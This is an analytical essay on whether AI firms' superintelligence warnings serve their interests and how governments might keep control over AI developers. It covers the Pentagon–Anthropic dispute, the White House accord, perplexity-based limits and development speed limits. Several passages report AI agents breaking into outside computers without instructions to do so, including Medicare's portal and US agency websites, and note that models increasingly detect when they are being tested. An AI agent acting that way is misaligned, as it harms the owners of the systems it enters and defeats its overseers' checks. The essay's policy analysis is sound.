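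David Sacks made the best-known accusation against an AI company in October 2025, when he was the White House's "AI czar". He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving the post. He argued that a federal AI agency would create a queue for model approvals and hold the United States back against China.

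In *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow (2026) suggests that AI companies have a motive to spread fear of superintelligence, because it might persuade the government to permit a truce in spending on better models and keep Chinese models out. He points out that customers can easily switch chatbots, so a company that stops spending on better models soon loses them. The companies would all gain from a truce, but antitrust law forbids one. A truce would also let Chinese open-weight models, which customers can run on their own computers, catch up from about four months behind.

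Some of the companies' behaviour fits this theory. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. Willison (2026) notes that Amodei has also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers, although Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Such a crackdown would protect Anthropic's revenue whether or not it made anyone safer. But companies that sincerely feared a race would also want limits that applied to their rivals, so the joint appeal doesn't show which motive is behind it.

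Whether a measure is self-serving depends partly on whom it binds. If the American companies waited six weeks and the Chinese developers carried on, Doctorow's four-month gap would shrink to about two and a half months. If everyone waited, the gap would stay the same, and if the government also banned the Chinese models, the American companies would be better off than before. Anthropic's delay binds only Anthropic, so it is evidence against capture, though six weeks is a fairly small sacrifice.

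Amodei's main defence is that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. These exemptions matter because compliance often costs a large company a smaller share of its revenue. A rule that cost every developer $50 million a year would take half the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million, but less than 0.1% of Anthropic's, which was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026. An exemption would spare the start-up this cost, but only until it grew into a serious competitor.

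Kahn thinks Sacks presents a false choice between regulation and competition, since San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison is fair for rules that set a standard anyone can meet, but a food inspector cannot close a restaurant just because the city already has enough. The Civil Aeronautics Board did have that kind of power over airlines. The danger of capture therefore depends heavily on whether an AI regulator could decide who may compete. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, warned that requiring a licence to train advanced models would make it hard for small companies and open-source developers to compete with large ones.

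Someone who suspects regulatory capture may still want AI to be regulated. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Distraction

O'Sullivan's essay describes Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices track their movements, content moderators traumatised by the material they have to watch, and facial recognition that identifies protesters. He argues that governments neglect these people while they prepare for machines that don't exist. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned labour and discrimination but placed its strongest obligations on developers of very large models.

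O'Shaughnessy, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had seen the same thing happen in Congress. When Altman testified in 2023, he proposed licences for future models and, in O'Shaughnessy's account, brushed off questions about privacy and copyright. The voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies that year covered only models more powerful than the best then available, which left the companies largely free of obligations for products they were already selling.

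These examples show that companies benefited from talking about the future, but not that Congress would otherwise have passed a law to protect warehouse workers. Congress had also failed to pass one before anyone in Washington discussed superintelligence. Governments can deal with both current and future harms, and O'Sullivan acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act tries to.

Some harms that were hypothetical in 2023 have also since happened. When O'Shaughnessy wrote, AI agents had not yet broken into another company's computers, but they did in July 2026. Other harms are both present and future. Surveillance of protesters is on O'Sullivan's list of present harms, and it is also an early version of what Amodei fears from autocrats with better AI. A law restricting facial recognition would help with both. Critics who call the warnings a distraction have a reasonable complaint about priorities,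 especially those of 2023, but a danger can distract from other harms and still be real.

### Self-appointed guardians

O'Sullivan's most serious charge is that the companies present themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians". They say superintelligence is coming and others would build it less carefully, so they must build it first. He thinks this reasoning rules out any real pause, because "speed becomes safety". In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses the companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without people's consent while claiming to respect democracy. Torres's objection depends on the danger being real, so it would be an odd reason to dismiss the warnings.

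People inside the companies confirm much of this. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said its staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI, said developers continue despite the risk because of commercial incentives and a belief that their competitors are less responsible.

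A company can sincerely fear AI and still build it. Suppose its leaders think the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a rival builds superintelligence first and 8% if they do. If they are sure that someone will build it, building it first is the safer choice. But the 8% depends on their own judgment of how careful they are. If three companies each believe they are the most careful, at least two are wrong, and all three will speed up.

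The companies have kept building. Ten days after OpenAI announced its August pause, it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its best public model. Anthropic waited 14 days, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competition. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found it absurd for the head of a leading AI company to worry about the speed of AI as though someone else controlled it.

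OpenAI also tried to check its chief executive's power by placing him under a non-profit board. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman soon returned while board members resigned. The episode shows that a board with the legal power to restrain a company may be unable to use it if the staff and the main investor object. It does not establish O'Sullivan's conclusion that the company had only ever cared about profit, because employees could have thought the dismissal unfair or badly handled.

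Governments have since left much of the oversight to the companies. Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that in September 2026 AI executives and Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment that put the companies' own boards in charge of audits. Under it, no public authority would receive the results or impose penalties. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety measures, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

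This charge has more evidence behind it than any other made against the companies, and it is the most directly relevant to state authority. Governments ordinarily decide whether a private group may impose a serious risk on everyone else, but at present the companies mostly decide this for themselves.

### Do people without a company to promote say the same?

The warnings are older than the AI companies. In 1951, Turing expected machines to take control, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* a year before OpenAI was founded in 2015. Alexander says that the company leaders who now warn about AI did so before they ran AI companies, and many of them before they joined the industry. They cannot have invented the idea to sell a product that didn't exist, although they may have found it useful later.

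O'Sullivan traces much of this history himself and grants that the early theorists clarified questions of control, but he objects that the idea became prominent because it had rich backers. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, funded research on AI risk and helped its supporters get into government. That funding can explain why so many people have heard the idea, but it doesn't show whether the idea is right.

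Researchers outside the companies worry too. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. In a similar survey from 2022, the typical answer was 5%, or 10% when the question mentioned losing control of AI, so the wording may make a considerable difference. The worry is therefore common among people with nothing to gain from Anthropic's share price, though their answers are opinions about systems that nobody has built.

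Coxon's warning came at some financial cost, because he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owned a stake in OpenAI, where he had worked before. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone before the decade is out. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt", and that many executives sounded calmer in the press than in private, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports. Hubinger and Marks, who both stayed at Anthropic, backed him in public. Coxon also said that he had not seen the company compromise on safety so far, but he feared that competition would force it to.

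Six weeks earlier, staff at several companies had published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could become too fast for people to understand or control the results. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

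A GitHub user copied the list of names on 28 July. The copy, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison gives a later total of 1,324. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed.

The letter is good evidence that concern is widespread among the people who build AI, but weak evidence that this concern is independent of the companies' interests. Almost half the names came from Anthropic, including its chief executive's. But 267 people signed anonymously, which makes a publicity campaign less likely. Coxon and Hubinger had both signed, so their statements in September were not entirely new evidence.

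### Motive and argument

An AI developer that warns about superintelligence may also be selling a product it presents as safer. That motive doesn't matter if the developer demonstrates the danger openly. But when the evidence is an internal test that outsiders can't inspect, the motive matters a great deal, because they have to rely on the developer's account.

Readers have reason to discount testimony about AI from a speaker who has an interest in being believed, but that interest can't make a sound argument unsound. Carlsmith wrote his six premises about power-seeking AI for a foundation in 2021, and by July 2026 he had joined Anthropic's staff and signed the letter. His change of job did not make the premises any less likely to be true. A speaker's motive does give readers a reason to look for objections the speaker may have left out. This applies to critics as well, since Baker is an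 investor and has reasons to want the public to be optimistic.

How much a warning should persuade a reader depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's private data reveal a serious danger. The company would issue a warning 90% of the time if they did, and 60% of the time if they didn't, because warnings bring it attention. Hearing the warning should then raise the reader's estimate only to 14%. Suppose instead that the warning comes from an employee who loses money by giving it, and who would give it 30% of the time if the data revealed a danger but only 5% of the time otherwise. The estimate should then rise to 40%. A second employee who had seen the same data would add much less, so a thousand signatures on a warning are much weaker evidence than a thousand separate discoveries.

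Much of the case for worrying about governments requires no trust in AI companies. Anyone can examine the arguments that power is useful for most goals and that robot soldiers would remove a check on rulers. In its account of secret loyalties, Forethought even names the heads of AI companies as the most likely culprits, which is unlikely to promote those companies. Claims about what is happening inside the companies require more trust because outsiders can't readily check them.

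| Developers' claim | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Models can break into a hardened network | A government institute's own tests | Very little |
| AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | METR's published estimate | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Future models will speed it up further | Nothing yet | The company's forecast |
| AI agents attacked outside computers without instructions to do so | Whether the break-ins happened | Most of the records that could show why |
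| No safety incident prompted Anthropic's delay | Almost nothing | Amodei's word |
| Senior staff are more afraid than they admit | Their public statements | Reports of private conversations |

The claims that depend most on trust are mainly about the speed of AI progress and the companies' own conduct. Distrust of the companies is therefore a reason to be less sure how soon the danger will arrive, but not to think it is far away. Companies that want to reassure investors or avoid regulation also have motives to play the danger down.

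## Do governments still hold the stronger hand?

A common reply to warnings about AI companies is that a government could simply shut one down. A frontier developer's staff, bank accounts and datacentres are all in some state's territory, and that state has police and an army. This argument allows for AI becoming extremely capable, but it requires the state to act before the company does.

### What a state can do to a company

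Governments can do a lot to a company before they send soldiers, but every option has conditions.

| Lever | What a government can do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Stop buying from the company | Another supplier that is nearly as good |
| Courts | Fine the company, freeze its money or order it to stop | Evidence, a law that applies and enough time |
| Electricity | Cut the power to a datacentre | To know which datacentre matters, and to be able to manage without it |
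| Chip exports | Keep advanced chips from developers abroad | Authority over the chipmakers, before they deliver |
| Secrecy law | Forbid the company to share a discovery | To know that the discovery exists |
| Nationalisation | Take the company over | Legal authority, and staff who will keep working |
| Force | Occupy the offices and datacentres | Soldiers and weapons that don't rely on the company's AI |

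Most of these levers work only if officials notice the danger in time and don't themselves depend on the company. If they learn about a dangerous model a year late, copies may already be running abroad. And a defence ministry that uses the company's AI to track incoming missiles can't cut off the company's electricity until it finds a replacement.

Most governments also have far fewer ways to control frontier AI developers than the United States or China, because none of those developers is based in their territory. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, as Görgen recounts. Australia could sue OpenAI or block its products, but Australian police can't enter its offices in San Francisco.

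### Anthropic against the Department of Defense

The clearest test so far began in autumn 2025. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on military use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

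The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how little Anthropic could do to enforce these bans, which existed only in the contract. The company couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or switch off a copy once the military had it.

Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that surveillance law was out of date. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other suppliers had not raised these concerns and would never have a veto over the department.

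On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei refused, pointing out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

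On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within about a week, the Treasury had removed Claude and several other departments had blocked or suspended it. But the military gave itself six months to phase Claude out.

Losing the military as a customer did Anthropic only modest harm. Its main agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years, less than 0.2% of the company's revenue at its August rate. Hegseth's ban on contractors was far more dangerous, because Anthropic rents computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all have military contracts.

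On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down that ban in California. She ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that no law allowed Hegseth to order such a boycott. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin left the department free to choose its own suppliers.

The department won the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic can't change a copy the military already has, but it decides how each new version behaves, and the majority thought the department couldn't be expected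 to use old versions for ever. The dissenting judge warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same designation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

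So the state could drop a supplier that displeased it, and the courts limited how far it could go beyond that. But the appeals court did not rule until almost seven months after the designation. If METR's measured pace held, the length of the tasks AI could complete would have grown three- to fourfold in that time. The delay mattered less because the government had acted first and gone to court afterwards. A government that needed a judge's permission before stopping a company might have to wait just as long.

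The dispute also showed that the government depended on Anthropic to some extent. By April, according to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. The NSA is part of the department that had called Anthropic a risk.

### Can a state tolerate a company with this much power?

The dispute led the technology analyst Ben Thompson to make an argument about sovereignty in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. He starts from Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He argues that if AI is that important, a company that builds it and sets terms for the army is creating a rival centre of power, which no state will tolerate. In his view, Anthropic would have to accept a subordinate position, or the government would destroy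 it or remove Amodei. Thompson doesn't want Anthropic destroyed, and he agrees that current AI is nowhere near powerful enough to rival the US military.

Others made a more democratic version of the case. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he thinks a company embedded in military systems can't expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* treats the clash between state and corporation as inevitable, because a state must have a monopoly on force. It contrasts this with the view of the policy writer Dean Ball, who saw the government's threats as an erosion of democracy.

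Thompson's argument is sound for a company that the state cannot replace, but Anthropic wasn't one. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump cut Anthropic off. Refusing to sell something is also not a use of force. While several developers are within a few months of one another, the military loses little if one of them refuses. If one developer were far ahead, the same two contract clauses could determine which wars the country was able to fight.

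The dispute is therefore better evidence that a state can coerce a company than that a company can threaten a state. This is only partly reassuring, because a supplier that can refuse to help with mass surveillance is a small check on whoever runs the government, and by some estimates, heads of government pose the larger risk.

### An accord without an enforcer

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. It asks developers to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

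1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, both in training and in use. They should also keep models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

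A well-run company would want all of this anyway. But the accord is voluntary, and the reports go only to the board. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) notes that companies also seem free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, spoke of "consequences" for breaking the agreement but didn't say what they would be. Trump suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry, without naming its members or its powers.

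The accord mentions that laws might follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who still advises Trump on AI, treated the job as done.

Trump could presumably have demanded more. Seven months earlier, a single post from him had made agencies across the government drop Anthropic. The accord is therefore weak evidence that AI companies have become too strong to regulate. But the accord does little to help officials notice a danger in time.

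In mid-2026, OpenAI's agents reached US government websites belonging to the Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. OpenAI didn't notice the intrusions. Görgen writes that researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found them. Under the accord, an auditor who made the same discovery would report it to OpenAI's board, which would not have to tell either agency.

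### The cryptography request

Encryption protects a government's messages as well as its citizens' bank accounts. While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and, separately, at OpenAI found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

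The report relied on unnamed sources. Faisal (2026) points out in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed it a day later. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but said it was unclear whether every company had agreed. On 8 December the NSA pushed back on the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

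The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December doesn't mention a pause. The companies wrote that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

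It is hard to tell from this whether the companies did what the NSA reportedly wanted. They publicly endorsed an argument against slowing down, yet some of their restrictions resemble a partial pause. In mid-November, before the reports came out, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break encryption, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

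How the government found out matters more than whether anyone paused. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that the NSA said in its public warning on 2 December that leading AI companies had disclosed the discoveries. These companies chose to tell the government, whereas a company that wanted to overpower a state would have good reason to keep such a discovery secret, since it might eventually let the company read the messages of the officials trying to stop it.

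But the NSA had itself spent months using AI to test encryption standards, according to Faisal. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the US government has a much stronger hand than the accord suggests. But it would depend heavily on the NSA, which he thinks is the only federal agency with the skills and staff for this work. The secrecy also makes it hard for the public to judge whether the government is blocking models because they are dangerous or for some other reason.

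According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responded to the companies' statement by reminding them of their promise in the White House accord to act responsibly. Such a reminder may be enough while the companies want to cooperate, but it would not stop a company that didn't.

### How Washington and Beijing judge the danger

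Trump's public position on AI has shifted. On 14 September 2026 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). By early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

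The order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" came between the first two of these remarks, on the same day as the accord. Trump had complained that the word "artificial" made the technology sound "fake". The order doesn't mention risk, so the new name isn't evidence that the government accepts the developers' warnings.

The task force that Trump announced on 4 October is a better sign of official concern. Trump chose Clayton to lead it, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and VandeHei thinks the agency's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice.

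Trump's "hoax" remark was about AI destroying humanity. He has taken the idea of a company defying the state much more seriously. When he cut off Anthropic in February, he called it an "out-of-control" company and wrote that "WE will decide the fate of our Country". His administration seems to worry more about suppliers disobeying than about AI systems doing so. It punished Anthropic for two clauses in a contract, but left the AI industry to police itself after the industry's agents had broken into other people's computers.

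In China, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, came much closer to the developers' warnings. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), published in November, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

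These warnings are about people losing control of AI, which is a different danger from companies challenging the Chinese Communist Party. The essay also doesn't have the force of law, although the journal that published it reflects official thinking. But it weakens the claim that only companies with something to sell take loss of control seriously, since the Party has no interest in promoting Anthropic or OpenAI.

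### Should the state own the developers?

If AI could give a company more power than a government, one answer is for the government to own the company. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for this from the American left in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy rich men, and sees its ownership as a struggle over sovereignty that the people must win. He would have the government use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without paying their owners.

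American law makes this difficult. The Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property it takes. In late September Anthropic was aiming for a value above $2 trillion and OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding at about $1.4 trillion, so buying both at those prices would cost at least $3.4 trillion. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct what companies produce, which is much less than confiscating them. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress.

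The government would also need the companies' staff. It could seize the chips and the models, but researchers could resign, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. This obstacle will shrink if AI takes over more of the research, but by then the companies might also be much harder to seize.

The main objection to public ownership is that it would shift concentrated power to the state. A president who took over a developer would command its AI as well as the army. Forethought warns against a single government project for much the same reason. Ackerman himself objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in what he calls the "Security State", but nationalisation could give it complete control of their models.

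Supporters of public ownership could answer that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. That is an advantage, provided that the president doesn't use the AI to stay in power against the voters' will. The government could guard against this with safeguards such as an independent board or several competing public laboratories, but it would have to set them up before it took control of the models.

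The dispute with Anthropic shows what government ownership might take away. In February 2026 the company could refuse to supply the Pentagon with AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and then defend itself in court. If the government had owned Anthropic, Hegseth could have given the same instruction to a public employee.

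## What would keep governments in control?

A government can constrain AI developers without owning them. By December 2026, people inside and outside the companies had proposed that governments limit how capable AI models become, put inspectors inside the companies, make developers share what they build, or ban superintelligence outright. Most of the proposals aim to keep AI systems under human control or to stop one company from pulling far ahead of the rest. They would do less to restrain a president who commands AI, and very little to prevent a gradual loss of control.

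### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI said in its statement of 30 November that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each new capability threshold. According to Constantin, OpenAI would base the first threshold on people's ability to monitor how models behave. This makes the proposal mainly a defence against AI systems overriding people.

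A limit on superintelligence might also make a coup by a company harder. If the leading company had to wait at a threshold until its safeguards were ready, its rivals could catch up. But the limit wouldn't stop a president from replacing soldiers with robots that were only as capable as soldiers.

Thresholds need a measure of capability, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026) had argued for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that AI gets its intelligence mostly from learning to predict a huge body of text, and that developers' other techniques mostly put that intelligence to use.

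A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, find the negative natural logarithm of each, and average the results. This average is the log-perplexity, and perplexity is its exponential:

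perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, the average is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. In effect, the model is choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

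OpenAI published the scores of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. This means perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14% a year.

### Does predicting text well make a model dangerous?

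Perplexity is an average, so it can hide large differences in how well a model predicts particular pieces of text. A model that gives one correct token a probability of one half and the next a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 4, the same as a model that gives each a probability of one quarter. A model could become much better at writing code that attacks power stations while its perplexity over a large body of text hardly changed.

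Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure also covers only pretraining. OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while developers taught models to reason through hard problems and work as agents. A limit on perplexity alone could have allowed all of these advances, which is the strongest reason not to rely on it.

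O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, adds that perplexity can't show what an AI agent will do once it has the password to an online service. He would instead test in isolated environments whether a model completes tasks and stays within its permissions. Such tests measure dangerous behaviour more directly, but models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. It would probably be much harder for a model to disguise how well it predicts text.

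Different companies' results are also hard to compare, because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one sixteenth. One treats the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 16 on it. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of one quarter, and has a perplexity of 4. Scoring models per letter instead of per token would fix this, but the companies would still need the same test text. OpenAI used private code for its test, and if it published that code, other developers' models could learn it in training. An independent agency could keep a secret text and test every company's models on it.

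Mowshowitz still thinks perplexity is useful as one measure among several, initially for tracking successive models from the same company. He quotes a METR employee who considers it a better basis for limits than computing power, since developers keep getting more out of the same number of chips. A sensible rule might treat a sharp fall in perplexity as a reason to test a model more thoroughly, and base the decision about whether to continue on the test results.

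OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. The education writer Stephen Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI says society should decide how far AI may exceed people, and a company could hardly decide that for society. But the proposal can't restrain any company until someone sets the limit and chooses who will enforce it.

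### Amodei's five principles

On the same day, Amodei (2026) asked for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require companies to assess the risks of their models and submit to testing and audits. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as its employees. His last two principles are a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a slower pace for frontier development as a whole.

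An earlier framework from Anthropic shows one way a regulator might enforce such rules. As The Decoder describes it, companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and tell an agency about serious security incidents within 15 days. Each would hire an evaluator with no financial ties to it, and a system of ratings and assignments would prevent companies from picking the most lenient one. The framework also includes penalties for false statements and the power to block risky models.

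Embedded evaluators could help guard against a coup as well as against misaligned AI. Someone who can read a company's internal messages and watch a model in training is far more likely to notice a secret loyalty than an auditor who sees only the finished model. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and the White House Accord encourages similar steps. But a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also send them away, and a chief executive planning a coup would do so.

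The speed limit is the most unusual of the five. Amodei notes that companies have used AI for years to help build AI, for instance by having it write code that filters training data. He calls the other extreme "full RSI", in which models build their successors without any human involvement or understanding. To keep companies away from it, he would make them wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.

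Anthropic itself has promised to wait only 14 days, although The Straits Times reports that the wait could get longer. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers the promise grossly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic could no longer stop AI after six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 360 to 540. He compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who slows to 85 instead of stopping the car.

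Making a company wait between generations of AI slows progress more as each generation takes less time to build. A 14-day wait makes little difference when a generation takes three months, but it halves the speed when a generation takes two weeks. The table adds a wait after every generation to the earlier invented example, in which each generation doubles the AI's capability and takes half as long to build as the last. The first generation takes 90 days, and there is no minimum build time.

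| Waiting period | Time until AI is about 1,000 times as capable |
|---|---:|
| None | 180 days |
| 14 days | 306 days |
| 60 days | 720 days |
| 90 days | 990 days |

These delays are overestimates, because researchers would surely make progress with older models during each wait. Even so, the example suggests Häggström is right about the 14 days, which would add about four months at most. The legal version could add well over a year, which might be enough time to pass a law or to discover that a model was misaligned.

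Inspectors would need a way to tell whether a company was observing the wait. Employees might use the new model for research under another name, or the company might describe a large improvement as a small one. That is another reason to have evaluators inside the building. They would also need an agreed definition of "significantly greater capabilities", and a measure such as perplexity might help to provide one.

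### Should a company slow down alone?

Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. In his view, a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. People who agree with him want the leading companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness.

Amodei answers with his earlier argument about authoritarian states and adds that he believes people can build advanced AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He has also called the company's six-week delay to its next model "very substantial", and more than 100 of its staff are moving to safety work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

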